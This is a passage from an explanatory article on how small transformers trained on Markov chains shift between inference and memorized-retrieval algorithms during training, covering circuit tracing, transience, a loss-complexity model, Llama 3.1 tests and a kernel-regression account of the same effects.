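| N = 64 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| N = 2,048 | 0.17 | 0.18 |

A randomly initialized model gave 0.34, twice the 0.17 at N = 2,048, but Park and colleagues consider the new chains a more meaningful comparison because a random model's neurons probably have arbitrary weights. Compared with the new chains, the evidence for memorized rows is clear at N = 4 but weak at N = 64, even though the fully trained model relies on Bi-Ret there. This may be partly because 64 chains have 640 rows and the MLP has only 256 neurons, so it can't use a separate neuron for each row. Park and colleagues found that rebuilding a row requires combining more neurons as N grows. Making the MLPs much narrower also weakened both retrieval algorithms, as one would expect if the MLPs store the matrices.

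The attention patterns also changed with the phases. In a model with one attention head per layer and N = 64, the first layer spread its attention over most of the context during the Uni-Inf phase, as counting states requires. In the Bi-Inf phase, it attended almost entirely to the previous state, and the second layer attended to the matching positions, as in an induction head. In the Bi-Ret phase, the first layer attended to the previous state and partly to the current one, while the second layer's attention became nearly uniform again. Park and colleagues call this evidence preliminary. It is consistent with the four algorithms, but they didn't intervene on the attention heads to test what each does.

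### The circuits behind the algorithms

Gibson and colleagues at Princeton did intervene, and they also reproduced the four phases. NTT Research partly funded their work. Their version of Bi-Ret also counts the probability of the first state, which would change the prediction in the example above from 0.20 to 0.25.

To trace the circuits, they treated the transformer as a network of connections between its attention layers and MLPs. They disabled one connection at a time by replacing its signal with the signal's average over many sequences, and measured how much the predictions changed. The connections that mattered formed a different circuit in each phase. For Uni-Inf, the first attention layer averages the states in the context, and the first MLP turns the average into a prediction. For Uni-Ret, both MLPs use the same average and the current state to look up a memorized row. Bi-Inf uses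 an induction head, which in this model runs mostly through the first MLP.

The circuit for Bi-Ret was new. Gibson and colleagues describe it as an encoder, a pool and a decoder:

φ = (1/n) Σᵢ λ(sᵢ₋₁, sᵢ)

prediction = ψ(sₙ, φ)

The first attention layer and the first MLP encode each pair of neighboring states as a vector, λ(sᵢ₋₁, sᵢ). The second attention layer averages these vectors over the whole context to get φ, which explains why its attention is nearly uniform. The second MLP, ψ, combines φ with the current state sₙ to predict the next state. This circuit needs the first MLP because the encoding has to be nonlinear. Attention alone can only add a vector for the first state of the pair to a vector for the second. The average of such sums would depend only on how often each state occurs, and the bigram information would be lost.

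Gibson and colleagues call φ a task vector. To test its role, they ran the model on a sequence from one training chain but replaced φ with the one from a sequence of another chain. The model then predicted the next state using the other chain's matrix and the original sequence's current state. This is much stronger evidence for retrieval than an attention pattern, since it shows that changing φ changes which memorized matrix the model uses. Tests with simple decoders also suggest that φ records how probable each training chain is rather than the transition frequencies.

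The traced circuit is less complete for the models with N = 64 and N = 128, which performed poorly when only the circuit's connections were active. Restoring single connections helped little. Replacing φ still had the expected effect, so the general structure seems right, but other parts of the network must also contribute. The same structure can also carry out inference. In a simplified network with only the encoder, pool and decoder, predictions on new chains approached those of Bi-Inf when N was large and φ had about 100 dimensions, enough to hold a full ten-by-ten matrix. Finding this circuit in a model is therefore not enough to show that the model is retrieving memorized chains.

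### Markov chains in Llama 3.1

Park and colleagues also tested the versions of Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. They wrote the ten states as the digits 0 to 9, separated by commas, and used chains from the same Dirichlet distribution. Even when the prompt didn't mention Markov chains, the models' errors were between those of Uni-Inf and Bi-Inf, and larger models did better. Telling the 70-billion-parameter model that the sequence was Markovian, and that the next state depends only on the last one, reduced its error significantly.

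A model whose error falls between those of two algorithms isn't necessarily mixing them. It could be using bigram statistics imprecisely, or using an algorithm that isn't among the four. Park and colleagues didn't break down Llama's predictions to find out, but they suggest doing so in future work. Such models can probably use more than bigrams. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Learn to Predict Hidden Markov Models In-context*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen and Llama models sequences from hidden Markov models. With enough context, the models' accuracy often came close to the theoretical optimum, especially when the sequences were fairly predictable and the influence of the hidden chain's starting state faded quickly. Qwen2.5-7B did better than a bigram predictor, which can't be optimal in this setting because earlier tokens also carry information about the hidden state.

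## How the algorithms displace one another during training

The phase map shows the main algorithm at each point in training, but near the boundaries a model's predictions match no single algorithm. Park and colleagues therefore described every stage of training as a mixture. Their method, linear interpolation of algorithms (LIA), looks for the weighted average of the four algorithms' predictions that comes closest to the model's own:

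minimize the average of |p_model − Σₐ wₐ pₐ|², with every wₐ ≥ 0 and Σₐ wₐ = 1

Here p_model is the model's list of probabilities for the next state, pₐ is the list from algorithm a, and wₐ is that algorithm's weight. Weights cannot be negative, which stops one algorithm's errors from cancelling out another's. The fit uses only sequences from training chains.

In most settings the remaining error is around 0.001, rising to about 0.005 at the boundaries between phases. Park and colleagues call the fit almost perfect because the probabilities add up to 1. The average probability across ten states is only 0.1, but if 0.001 is the squared distance summed over all ten, a typical probability is off by about 0.01, which is still close.

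As a control, they repeated the analysis with four arbitrary predictors, including one that always chose state 0. The weights stayed roughly constant throughout training and showed no phases. When the fit included all eight predictors, the arbitrary ones got weights near zero. This was an easy test, since the arbitrary predictors were bad at the task, and it doesn't exclude a more plausible fifth algorithm. The weights are also hard to interpret where two algorithms predict nearly the same thing. Gibson and colleagues had this problem with the two unigram algorithms at large N, where both give every state nearly the same probability.

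### A run with 64 chains

With N = 64, the model starts with Uni-Inf. At roughly 600 steps, an induction head forms and Bi-Inf quickly takes over, so the error drops on both training chains and new chains. After about 1,000 steps, Bi-Ret begins to gain weight and slowly replaces Bi-Inf over the rest of the run. During this change, the error on training chains keeps falling while the error on new chains rises. Researchers had already seen this pattern, called transience, in other tasks.

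A rough calculation shows why the errors on training chains and new chains diverge. The tests use contexts of 400 states, so each of the ten states occurs about 40 times. Estimating ten probabilities from 40 transitions leaves a KL divergence of roughly 0.1, even if the model carries out Bi-Inf perfectly. On a training chain, Bi-Ret can remove almost all of this error, because 400 states are enough to identify which of the 64 chains produced them and the memorized matrix contains no sampling noise. On a new chain, Bi-Ret selects a wrong matrix, and its error is several times larger than 0.1. The training loss depends only on the training chains, so every small shift toward Bi-Ret lowers it.

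In the test with the repeating pattern 0, 1, 2, accuracy under Bi-Ret also dropped while the model was still improving at its training task.

Park and colleagues also used the LIA weights from training chains to predict the error on new chains. The predictions followed both the fall and the later rise in error, but the model always did slightly better than predicted. They suggest this may be because a circuit activates Bi-Ret more strongly for training chains, in which case no single set of weights could exactly describe the model's behavior on both training and new chains.

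These changes do not always show in the training loss. In a model with learned position embeddings and N = 128, Bi-Inf emerged only after a long period of Uni-Ret. At that point, the error changed sharply on new chains but barely on training chains.

### What moves the boundaries

Transience occurred mostly between N = 32 and N = 1,024. With 2,048 chains, Bi-Ret did not noticeably appear before training ended. These limits depend on the design of the model and the data.

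| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Embeddings four times as wide (256 instead of 64) | Bi-Inf requires N = 1,024 instead of 64 |
| Two states instead of ten | Bi-Inf almost never appears, even at N = 2,048 |
| Tokens that encode the latest transition | The Uni-Ret phase disappears |
| Learned position embeddings | Bi-Inf requires N = 256 |
| MLP hidden layers one sixteenth as wide | Bi-Inf requires only N = 32 |
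| MLP hidden layers four times as wide | Bi-Inf never appears at N = 64 |

Most of these effects are consistent with retrieval appearing sooner when the chains are easier to memorize. A wide model should be just as able to carry out Bi-Inf, so Bi-Inf is probably absent because the model learns retrieval first. Tokens that encode transitions work differently. With them, the model doesn't have to link neighboring states through attention, so Bi-Ret is no longer harder to learn than Uni-Ret, and it predicts better.

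The effect of width contradicts an earlier result. According to Park and colleagues, Kirsch and colleagues (2022) found that larger models are more likely to develop a general ability to learn new tasks from context. Park and colleagues saw the same thing when they trained every model for 10,000 steps. But when they gave every model the same estimated amount of computation (six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens), smaller models developed Bi-Inf more reliably.

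Park and colleagues conclude that larger models seemed better only because they learn faster per step, and that this also explains the earlier result. But they tested this on Markov chains, not on the tasks Kirsch and colleagues used. Comparing models at equal computation also favors small models in one respect, because a model four times as wide has about 16 times the parameters and so gets about a sixteenth of the steps. This comparison is useful for someone with a fixed computing budget, but neither it nor a comparison at equal steps isolates the effect of size.

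### A trade-off between loss and complexity

If retrieval gives a lower training loss, why does a model learn inference first? *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, which Daniel Wurgaft and Lubana wrote with Park, Tanaka and two others, explains this as a trade-off between loss and complexity. It treats training as Bayesian updating between two strategies, with a prior that favors the simpler one:

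log odds of retrieval over inference = γ · t^(1−α) · ΔL − C

Here t is the number of training steps, and ΔL is how much lower retrieval's loss is on the training tasks. C is the extra complexity of retrieval, which grows with N because retrieval must store every training task. To estimate C, the researchers compressed the code and data that each strategy needs, then raised the compressed sizes to a power β. As in the equation for personas in prompts, the exponent on t makes later evidence count for less, and a sigmoid turns the log odds into a weight. Here it is the weight of retrieval in the model's predictions.

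Early in training t is small, so C dominates and inference has the larger weight. The loss term keeps growing, and retrieval catches up when the two terms are equal:

t* = (C / (γ · ΔL))^(1/(1−α))

The delay should therefore grow faster than N. For example, if α is 0.5, doubling C and halving ΔL makes the delay 16 times as long. If the two strategies' predictions converged, ΔL would approach zero and the delay would approach infinity.

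Wurgaft and colleagues tested this on drawing balls from urns, linear regression and classification. For each set-up they fitted only α, β and γ, using some of the checkpoints from 11 training runs, and then predicted the model's outputs at the remaining checkpoints. Across 72 combinations of task and model settings, the average R² was 0.97 for regression, the average rank correlation was 0.97 for the urns, and the average agreement was 0.92 for classification. As predicted, the delay grew faster than the number of tasks, but the last two transitions they observed came later than predicted.

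The fitted β also fell as the MLPs got wider, which matches the effect of wide MLPs on the Markov-chain models. But because β comes from the fit, this describes the effect of width but doesn't explain it. Another weakness, which the researchers acknowledge, is that a short program isn't necessarily easy for a transformer to implement. They also considered only two strategies and fitted only predictions on training tasks, so they have yet to extend the equation to all four algorithms or to new tasks.

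### A race between circuits, and a capacity limit

The equation compares complete strategies, but a network has to build each one gradually. Gibson and colleagues studied how this happens, starting with the sudden change from Uni-Inf to Bi-Inf. They reduced the transformer to a few parameters, two of which control this change. One sets how strongly the first layer attends to the previous state, and the other sets how strongly the second layer matches the current state to its earlier occurrences.

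Weak correlations in the data push both parameters in the right direction. For example, in a randomly drawn chain, the previous state is slightly more likely to come next than its overall frequency suggests, so attending to it helps a little. The parameters grow slowly until attention becomes selective, and then the loss drops abruptly. As the researchers' theory predicted, removing the correlation with the previous state made attention to that state grow with the square of time instead of linearly. The theory also predicts how the time to form an induction head depends on sequence length, but that prediction doesn't hold for more sophisticated optimizers and position encodings.

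This time hardly depends on N, whereas memorizing takes longer when there are more chains. The result is a race, which Bi-Inf starts to win at about N = 94 in their models. Suppose the network's prediction is

θ · (prediction of circuit A) + (1 − θ) · (prediction of circuit B)

If A gives the correct next state a higher probability than B does, training increases θ, which makes the updates to A larger and the updates to B smaller. A can therefore prevail because of a small early lead, even if B would eventually predict better.

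Gibson and colleagues trained 64 models with N = 94 that differed only in random seed. Some formed an induction head early, while the others still had none after 50,000 steps. When the researchers slowed the learning of Bi-Inf, the threshold roughly doubled. When they gave the second MLP the identity of the chain each sequence came from, which speeds up memorization, the threshold rose about tenfold. Both changes moved the threshold in the predicted direction, which is strong evidence for the race.

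Even when Bi-Inf appears first, Bi-Ret can still replace it later. However, Gibson and colleagues expect Bi-Inf to last indefinitely above a second threshold, at about N = 7,000. They measured how long it took after Bi-Inf appeared for the training loss to fall below the lowest loss Bi-Inf can achieve. Falling below that level requires some memorization. The delay grew roughly as 1/(7,000 − N)². Extrapolating the share of chains that the models memorized gave a similar limit, about 5,000. Both figures are extrapolations, and a model that hasn't memorized its chains yet might still do so with more training.

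The second threshold probably reflects the network's capacity. In a simplified version of the Bi-Ret circuit, the limit grew roughly exponentially with the number of dimensions in the task vector, up to about 100. Removing a hidden layer from the MLP that decodes the task vector cut the limit to a tenth, but adding one to the encoder hardly changed it. The difficulty therefore seems to be turning the task vector into the right probabilities rather than recognizing the chain.

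This reason for lasting generalization differs from the one in the loss-complexity equation, where the delay becomes infinite only if retrieval loses its advantage on the training tasks. With a capacity limit, retrieval could still have the lower loss in principle, but the network couldn't carry it out.

### Strategies that help each other

Competition alone doesn't fully explain the results in a related task. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, trained two-layer transformers without MLPs to label handwritten characters. Each prompt showed two characters with their labels, followed by a third from the same class as one of the two. The labels stayed the same throughout training, so a model could either copy the label from the prompt or recall it from its weights.

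The models first copied and later switched to recall, but they recalled only labels that also appeared in the prompt. Singh and colleagues could tell the two strategies apart by swapping the two labels. A model that copies gives the swapped label, while a model that recalls gives the one from training.

During the switch, the heads in the first attention layer went from attending to the previous token to attending to the current one. The second layer hardly changed. When the researchers put the second layer from the final model into earlier versions of the model, those versions behaved as before.

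Sharing the second layer helps copying emerge. On data that required copying, a new model learned very slowly, but it learned quickly when the researchers gave it the finished second layer from the original run. Second layers from the middle of a run on data that required recall also helped a new model learn to copy, but those from late in that run did not. So recall helps copying emerge while recall is still developing, but blocks copying once recall is fully developed.

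Singh and colleagues then removed recall's advantage by making one of the example images identical to the image the model had to label. With this change, copying persisted, and in 12-layer models it showed no sign of fading by the end of training. The strategy that is learned faster therefore need not be transient if it also works as well as the other in the long run.

The algorithms in the Markov-chain models may help each other too, since the first layer attends to the previous state in both Bi-Inf and Bi-Ret. Park and colleagues leave open whether the algorithms develop independently or interact.

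### Transience without competing circuits

In *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, Turnbull and Simon (2026) show that transience can arise without circuits. They studied kernel regression, which combines fixed features of the input and can't develop new ones. The model had to do linear regression in context. Each prompt contained pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), where yᵢ was β·xᵢ plus noise, and the model had to predict y for a new input x. Each vector β defined a task, and the training data contained only a limited number of them.

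Turnbull and Simon broke the retrieval solution for this problem down into polynomials in the prompt. The first-degree part predicts from the average training task. The main third-degree part is proportional to (Σᵢ yᵢ xᵢ) · x, with a correction for the average task. This part estimates β from the prompt, so it also works for new tasks. Higher-degree parts depend on finer statistics of the training tasks, such as their skewness, and pull the estimate toward the memorized tasks.

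Kernel regression learns the low-degree parts first, so it approximates inference before it reaches retrieval, and its error on new tasks falls and then rises. The approximation can be rough. With L examples in d dimensions, the third-degree part captures a fraction L/(L + d + 1) of the inference solution, or 64% for 16 examples in eight dimensions.

The theory also makes a prediction for transformers, which do learn new features. If they memorize through the finer statistics of the training tasks, removing those statistics should delay memorization even when the number of tasks stays the same. Turnbull and Simon trained 12-layer transformers on 256 tasks and varied the tasks' kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails of a distribution are. Reducing kurtosis delayed memorization, and with zero kurtosis the model continued to generalize until training ended. The number of tasks may therefore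 matter mainly because a larger random sample of tasks looks more like the distribution it came from.

Turnbull and Simon call transience underfitting, while Gibson and colleagues call it a form of overfitting. The descriptions are compatible because they refer to different stages. While a model generalizes, it underfits the training tasks because it hasn't yet reached the lowest possible training loss. It overfits when it later memorizes those tasks and its error on new ones rises.

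The more important disagreement is about whether transience requires separate circuits that compete. Suppose a model has learned the low-degree part of the retrieval solution and a fraction s of all the rest. If the low-degree part equals the inference solution, the model's prediction is exactly

(1 − s) · inference + s · retrieval

In an LIA fit, this would look like one algorithm replacing another, even though the model is only completing a single function. A good fit therefore can't show that two circuits are competing. The better evidence for separate circuits in the Markov-chain models comes from experiments in which Gibson and colleagues changed the task vector or the speed of learning.

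Turnbull and Simon derived their result only for linear regression, and no one has yet shown that Bi-Inf is a simpler version of Bi-Ret in the same sense. Their theory predicts that, with enough data, kernel regression memorizes any finite set of tasks. Transformers could still have a second threshold, because kernel regression can use more features as its data grow, while a transformer has a fixed number of parameters.
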